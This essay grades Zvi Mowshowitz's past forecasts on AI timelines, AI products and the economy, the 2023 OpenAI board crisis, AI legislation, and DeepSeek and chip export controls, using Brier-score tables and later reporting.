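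Others went further. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, reports that the AI Futures Project now gave a 35% to 65% chance of AI matching or beating top human experts at virtually all intellectual work by the end of 2027. According to Dwarkesh Patel's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the chance of an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year at one in three. Mowshowitz thought some people were overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He also complained that they should have changed their minds months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace all along.

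Mowshowitz assumes that a superhuman AI researcher will quickly lead to AI that is superhuman at everything, because it can build its own successors. Tadepalli replies that METR's evidence concerns only AI research, and that getting better at other kinds of work may require data from the outside world, which faster AI research might not supply. If so, Mowshowitz could be right that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 or 2028 and still be years too early about superintelligence. His forecast is *open*.

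As far as the two milestones are comparable, November 2026 reversed what he had said about 2027 in September 2025. The earlier change wasn't necessarily a mistake, because he had said that surprises would shorten timelines, and 2026 had many. But a rule that lengthens timelines after a quiet year and shortens them after a dramatic one will fit any sequence of events. To test it, he would have to say in advance how likely a dramatic year is.

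In August 2026 he offered a more general argument for short timelines, based on the history of the universe. He said each major stage has lasted about a tenth as long as the one before, so anyone who expects twenty more uneventful years needs to explain why the pattern would stop. If every stage really is ten times shorter than the last, even an endless series of them takes only about 1.1 times as long as the first. The argument is weakened because people choose the stages in hindsight and remember more milestones from recent times. It also doesn't give a date. In *AI #195* (2026), he wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, then added, "We also might not," so that post doesn't give a date either.

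One of his November forecasts, about when P versus NP will be settled, has a deadline this month. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. After the Riemann proof, the odds on a real-money prediction market that someone would settle it before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within a week. Mowshowitz called the move an overreaction, although he thought 5% had been too low and had no strong opinion on the new price. He thought the market's 16% for a verified answer by the end of 2026 was too high and its odds for 2029 and later were too low. If nobody settles the problem by January, he will have been on the winning side of the 2026 question.

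### Products, agents and mundane utility

He gave his clearest numerical forecasts on AI products and the economy in *2024 ACX Predictions*. He saw Manifold's price before answering the first two questions below, but not before answering the other two.

| Question for 2024 | His estimate | Manifold | Outcome | Brier, his | Brier, Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot with almost no limits on sexual or violent requests gets 10 million daily users | 40% | 51% | No | 0.160 | 0.260 |
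| White-collar workers unionize against automation | 10% | 20% | No | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| US unemployment is above 4% late in the year | 35% | 46% | Yes | 0.423 | 0.292 |
| The S&P 500 share index rises over the year | 72% | 78% | Yes | 0.078 | 0.048 |

He beat the market on both AI questions and lost to it on both economic ones, and their average scores are nearly equal (0.168 for him, 0.160 for Manifold). On the chatbot question, he doubted that any company would accept the bad publicity or take the trouble to train a model to answer such requests well. The union question required significant organizing in at least three of five fields: law, finance, medicine, media and tech. He thought doctors would fight automation by lobbying instead, and he considered organizing in law or finance very unlikely. He gave the question a probability of "10% at most", so the table slightly understates how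 well he did.

He also agreed with a 90% chance that OpenAI would begin training GPT-5 in 2024. This forecast cannot be scored because the answer depends on whether "GPT-5" means OpenAI's next big model or the one that eventually got the name. OpenAI announced that May that it had started training its next frontier model, and the large model it had in development that year was released as GPT-4.5. The AI Futures Project thinks the model called GPT-5 was probably built on the same base as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had finished by May 2024.

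He was too optimistic about AI agents, which carry out tasks for the user instead of just answering. In September 2025 he said he was surprised that nothing could yet handle his email properly, given how capable the models had become. AI 2027 had predicted that spring that the personal assistants of mid-2025 would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable, and would struggle to catch on. Mowshowitz understood the obstacles once he ran into them. The agents of the time worked slowly in a browser separate from the user's open tabs, and giving them passwords was risky. He thought a new Anthropic product, Claude for Chrome, could be dramatically better if Anthropic had implemented it well, but that condition means his forecast cannot be scored.

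Mowshowitz calls the everyday usefulness of present AI, as opposed to its long-run dangers, "mundane utility." His newsletter has paired sections on the ways language models offer it and the ways they don't, and *AI #197*, from December 2026, still had both. He doesn't treat usefulness as a measure of how close AGI is. In 2025 he thought most of the visible progress came from people finding better ways to use abilities models already had.

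His own work shows how uneven the benefits are. By August 2026 he was running his finished posts through a model to catch typos, factual errors and weak arguments. According to The Cognitive Revolution's notes on that interview, the posts got better but took longer. He dropped one model that would give 99% confidence that something was an error and be wrong half the time. In December he judged OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, more intelligent than before but less useful in many ways, and he kept using mostly Claude Opus 5.5.

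### Growth, jobs and stocks

In January 2024, while explaining why he favored Biden for reelection, Mowshowitz wrote that AI would contribute more to economic growth every year. He did not say how much, or whether he meant spending on AI or the productivity of people using it, so the forecast cannot be scored.

A data center adds to GDP while it is being built, even if it never makes anyone more productive. But some benefits of using AI don't show up in economic figures. For example, a better newsletter that takes longer to write doesn't raise measured output per hour.

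The economist Tyler Cowen had suggested that AI might add half a percentage point to annual growth. In September 2025, Mowshowitz said that investment in AI had already added more than that, before counting any other effect, because capital spending counts directly toward GDP. But GDP excludes imports. If a company spends $10 billion on a data center, including $7 billion on foreign equipment, the project adds about $3 billion to GDP. Mowshowitz made no allowance for imports, so he had not shown that AI was already adding half a point to growth.

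In 2023, US unemployment stayed below 4% even as inflation fell. Mowshowitz had bet that unemployment would not rise above 4%, and in his review of the year he said he suspected AI was part of the reason it didn't. This was his boldest suggestion about jobs, but he offered no mechanism or way to test it, so it cannot be scored. It looks doubtful because unemployment rose above 4% in 2024, when more people were using better models.

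By September 2025 he thought AI might already be hurting entry-level hiring without affecting total employment much. He argued that a company that expects not to need junior staff in three years has little reason to train them now, even if it has work for them today. He also thought radiologists' pay was high because people had avoided the field, expecting AI to take it over. The argument about hiring is plausible, but he gave no figures for either case. He also said that AI might be creating more jobs than it destroyed, perhaps even at entry level, so no employment figure could contradict everything he said.

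He admitted misjudging the stock market. In February 2023 he wrote that AI could help or hurt established companies, so he put the chance of a rise in share prices only one percentage point above what past returns implied. The S&P 500 gained 24% that year. He wrote afterward that the benefit to established firms had been obvious and that he should have added a few points instead of one. The index had risen in 68% of past years, and for 2024 he added four points to reach 72%. The prediction market Manifold put the chance of a rise at 78%, and the index gained another 23%.

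## His forecasts on the OpenAI board crisis, AI laws and China

When Mowshowitz writes about company politics and legislation, he mostly argues about who is right and what should happen. He rarely gives a probability, so there are few forecasts to score. But he wrote at length as events unfolded, so readers can check his explanations against later evidence.

### Why OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman

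On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A nonprofit controlled the company, and the board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. By Monday 505 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, and late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return.

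On the Monday, Mowshowitz published *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* (2023), which gave a timeline but no odds on Altman's return. Bettors on Polymarket put the chance at about 10% that day and 55% the next morning, hours before the deal for his return. Mowshowitz took a firm position only on the firing itself, which he said the board had botched whatever its reasons.

Two days later he said he thought the firing came out of a fight for control of the board that Altman had started. One director, Helen Toner, had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's signals of commitment to safety unfavorably with those of its rival Anthropic. Altman reprimanded her for it and then tried to have her removed. If she had gone, he could have filled the board with allies, so four of the six directors fired him while they still had the votes. Mowshowitz added that nobody outside knew what had motivated them.

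Much of this has proved right, including Mowshowitz's view of Altman's move against Toner. By March 2024, in *OpenAI: The Board Expands*, he believed that Altman had misrepresented some directors' views to others in order to get rid of Toner. A year later Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had told Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, that another director, Tasha McCauley, wanted Toner to leave, when McCauley had said no such thing. In *OpenAI #12* (2025), Mowshowitz wrote that Hagey had confirmed his story.

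Mowshowitz was less right about who started the crisis. The attempt to remove Toner may have brought it on, but Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had waited because most of the board was friendly to Altman until several directors left. He sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

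Mowshowitz also underrated the role of Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board made interim chief executive. In March 2024 the New York Times reported that she and Sutskever had both taken complaints about Altman to directors, some of whom feared the two would quit. Mowshowitz accepted that she had been involved, but he found it hard to believe that this fear was the board's main reason for firing Altman and thought her public denial could be literally true. According to Hagey, many of the complaints came from Murati, screenshots from her Slack account backed up much of Sutskever's evidence, and the board had counted on her support. Mowshowitz called that last point the big new fact but did not return to his doubts about the Times story.

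### Whether it was about safety

In *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony* (2025), Mowshowitz wrote that he had said at the time that the fight was mostly not about AI safety. His first post on the crisis was less clear. It listed among the things "we do know" that the board felt Altman was moving too fast and cared too little about safety. It also quoted Emmett Shear, whom the board had just hired to replace Murati, saying that the board had not fired Altman over any specific disagreement on safety.

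Others preferred the safety explanation. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, thought reporting by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel strongly supported it. They described a company split between people who wanted to release products quickly and people who wanted to approach AGI with caution.

The later evidence mostly favors Mowshowitz. Toner said when she resigned that the directors had not been trying to slow OpenAI down. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the firing for the new board, blamed a loss of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety. But several of the alleged lies were about safety reviews. Hagey reported that Altman claimed a joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 when it had approved one. He also allegedly told Murati that the legal department had exempted a later model from review, which the department's head denied.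 A director who fired Altman for lying about safety checks would have been acting on both distrust and concern about safety, so Mowshowitz's claim depends heavily on the word "mostly."

Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board about Q*, an OpenAI research project, shortly before the firing. Mowshowitz had a prediction market on whether the story was substantially true, and it stood at 29%. By the end of November he had concluded that Q* played no substantive role in the firing. *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), a survey of the OpenAI markets on Astral Codex Ten, found that traders agreed. His conclusion was *right*, since Q* was not a main reason for the firing in either Sutskever's testimony or Hagey's list of grievances.

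### What he expected of the new board

The deal left OpenAI with Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo as its three directors. D'Angelo had voted to fire Altman. Some of Altman's supporters declared total victory, but Mowshowitz thought they were trying to make it true by saying it. He considered the outcome still open because Altman didn't obviously control the new board. He also hoped Altman would use his new security to spend heavily on safety, though he called that outcome "very much an underdog".

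He was more definite in *OpenAI: Altman Returns* (2023). He very much did not expect the new directors to fire Altman again, and Altman still runs the company three years later. He also worried that the board would not find or share a true explanation, because Taylor's promise of a review was weakly worded. OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's findings. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that the firm's inquiry was narrow and produced no public report. Both forecasts were *right*, though the first was easy to make after nearly the whole staff had sided with Altman.

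He also said he would happily have invested in OpenAI at its $86 billion valuation if he had been able to and had thought it ethical. Investors valued the company at $157 billion the next October and at $500 billion a year after that.

By March 2024 Mowshowitz no longer thought the outcome was open. OpenAI had added Altman and three outsiders to the board, none with a background in AI. He expected them to let Altman do as he wanted, and in 2025 he wrote that Altman effectively controlled the company. The people who declared victory in November 2023 had been closer to the truth than he acknowledged. His view at the time can't be scored because he listed several possible outcomes without giving odds. He had also asked for a technical expert from outside the company and a clear advocate for safety, and he got part of this in August 2024, when OpenAI appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor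 who works on making AI systems safe and robust.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer whom Mowshowitz quoted at length that March, shows how much of this could have been put into numbers:

| Gwern's forecast, March 2024 | Probability | Outcome | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman is still chief executive on June 1 | 85% | Yes | 0.023 |
| Altman is on the new board | 60% | Yes | 0.160 |
| Sutskever leaves or has a smaller role by year's end | 90% | Yes | 0.010 |
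| Murati leaves or has a smaller role by year's end | 75% | Yes | 0.063 |
| OpenAI does not release the full report | 85% | Yes | 0.023 |
| Microsoft's observer seat becomes a voting seat | 25% | No | 0.063 |

The average is 0.06, which is excellent, although the question about Altman's seat was settled almost immediately. Mowshowitz said only that, when the investigation began, he would have put the chance of Altman staying in charge at about 85%. He said this after the investigation had cleared Altman, so he deserves little credit for it.

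### The departures of May 2024

In March, Mowshowitz warned that the longer Sutskever's position stayed unresolved, the worse a sign it was. Sutskever announced on May 14 that he was leaving, as Metz (2024) reported for Bloomberg in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*.

Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, left the same week. According to Fortune (2024), he said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities and had reached a breaking point. He also said that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products".

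OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Mowshowitz was still waiting in 2023 to see whether Altman would keep the promise. That November, he asked whether Sutskever and Leike would get the resources they needed, but he didn't predict an answer. Four people who worked on or closely with the team later told the New Yorker that it got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. The 20% and the 1% to 2% are shares of different totals, because OpenAI kept buying chips after July 2023. But when Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic, which suggests that she didn't think OpenAI was meeting it. In *OpenAI #16* (2026), Mowshowitz concluded that the promise had always been fake.

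In May 2024 Mowshowitz tried to show that safety researchers in particular were leaving OpenAI. He asked three chatbots to name the ten people who had mattered most to the company's work on AGI safety, and found that over 70% of those named had left. He took this as a sign of something worse than coincidence. A reader asked one of the chatbots the same question about people who had advanced OpenAI's AI capabilities, and 60% of them had left too. On a list of ten names, that gap is about one person. Mowshowitz had also mistakenly counted the policy researcher Miles Brundage as having left, and he corrected the post and apologized.

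His stronger evidence was the legal agreements. OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticize it, under threat of losing their equity, and had forbidden them to reveal the promise, so their silence was not evidence that they had no complaints. Mowshowitz thought the scandal was serious but expected it to have very little effect on OpenAI's ability to raise money. He was right, and the company raised $6.6 billion that October.

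Some of his conclusions will never be tested. For example, he still thinks that if the directors had explained their reasons from the start and otherwise handled the firing well, it would have succeeded and Murati could have become chief executive.

### AI laws and summits

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about very large training runs and share the results of safety tests. A few weeks later, Mowshowitz wrote that the order did not regulate AI in any meaningful way in the short term. He was right, as it put no limits on what companies could train or release. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

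At the summit at Bletchley Park in England that same week, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed in a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Mowshowitz found the text weak but was willing to call the event a success, largely because it led to promises of further summits in South Korea and France. The Paris summit, in February 2025, shifted the emphasis from safety to investment and adoption, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its closing statement. Mowshowitz called it an anti-safety summit. Both later summits took place, but they didn't build on Bletchley as he had hoped.

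California's bill SB 1047 would have required developers to write and follow safety plans for models that cost over $100 million to train, and would have let the state sue them if their negligence led to a disaster. Mowshowitz read the whole bill and defended it against critics who said it would crush startups, pointing out that almost no startups spent close to that much on a model. After OpenAI's secret agreements came to light, he cited the bill's protection for whistleblowers as another reason to want a bill like it. He was arguing for the bill rather than predicting that it would become law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky.

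Mowshowitz warned that this reasoning invited laws on each separate use of AI, which he thought would be more burdensome and do less to prevent catastrophe. California's next major law on advanced AI, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is weaker than SB 1047 but aimed at the same companies. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. His warning looks wrong for California but has some support elsewhere, since other states have passed laws on particular uses.

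In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Mowshowitz opposed both because they would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal safety rules. Again he was arguing about what should happen, so there is no forecast to score.

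### DeepSeek and chips for China

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model it said had cost under $6 million to train. DeepSeek calculated the figure, $5.576 million, by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It covers only the final training run and leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the price of buying the chips.

Mowshowitz took the $6 million figure seriously as the cost of that run, but he objected when people compared it with American companies' entire budgets. He was right about the accounting, which DeepSeek explains in its own technical report. He called V3 the best open model (one whose weights anyone can download) and thought it was plausibly as good as OpenAI's GPT-4o, though not as good as Anthropic's best.

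In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, and then an app that went to the top of Apple's download chart. On January 27 shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, fell 17%, cutting the company's market value by almost $600 billion. Mowshowitz mocked the timing, since investors had ignored DeepSeek's models and then panicked over an app. He didn't think cheaper AI was bad news for a company selling the chips to run it. Nvidia's shares set a new record that June, so he was right, though someone who bought at the close on January 27 was down about 20% in early April, when new tariffs hit the whole market.

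Mowshowitz disagreed with the many people who concluded that American export controls had failed, and the details support him. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules, and the US government closed that gap only in October 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. V3 showed that a good team could do a lot with slightly restricted chips, but that is little evidence of how it would do with far fewer or worse ones.

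By September 2025 Mowshowitz was worried that the Trump administration would let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a cut-down version of its newest generation of chips. This was one reason his p(doom) had gone up. The White House decided against the sale in November, but in December Trump allowed sales of the H200 instead, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 belongs to an older generation but is far more powerful than the H20, the best Nvidia chip China had been allowed to buy. Mowshowitz was wrong about the B30A but right that the controls were about to loosen. He gave no probability, so the warning cannot be scored.

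Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Mowshowitz that September, worries that the chip controls treat China as the enemy when AI that nobody controls is the more serious danger, and that they make cooperation harder. The objection is awkward for Mowshowitz because his own remedy requires rival countries to slow down together. He answers that China will build its own chip industry whatever the US sells it, so selling chips gives up an advantage for little in return. The disagreement is hard to settle with evidence because nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls.

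Mowshowitz regarded DeepSeek as a fast follower and thought benchmarks made Chinese models look closer to the best American ones than they were. The size of China's lag is a partial test of these views. R1 came out a little over four months after the preview of o1, the OpenAI model it most resembled. In December 2026 Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, used benchmark scores to estimate that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October the research group Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

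Mowshowitz was right that the American lead would survive R1, and the larger gap in cybersecurity fits his suspicion of general benchmarks. Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that American companies withhold from the public, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos only to selected organizations so that they could fix their software. But by the public numbers, the lag has not grown since R1 appeared, so if the controls are holding China back, they have at best kept the gap from closing.
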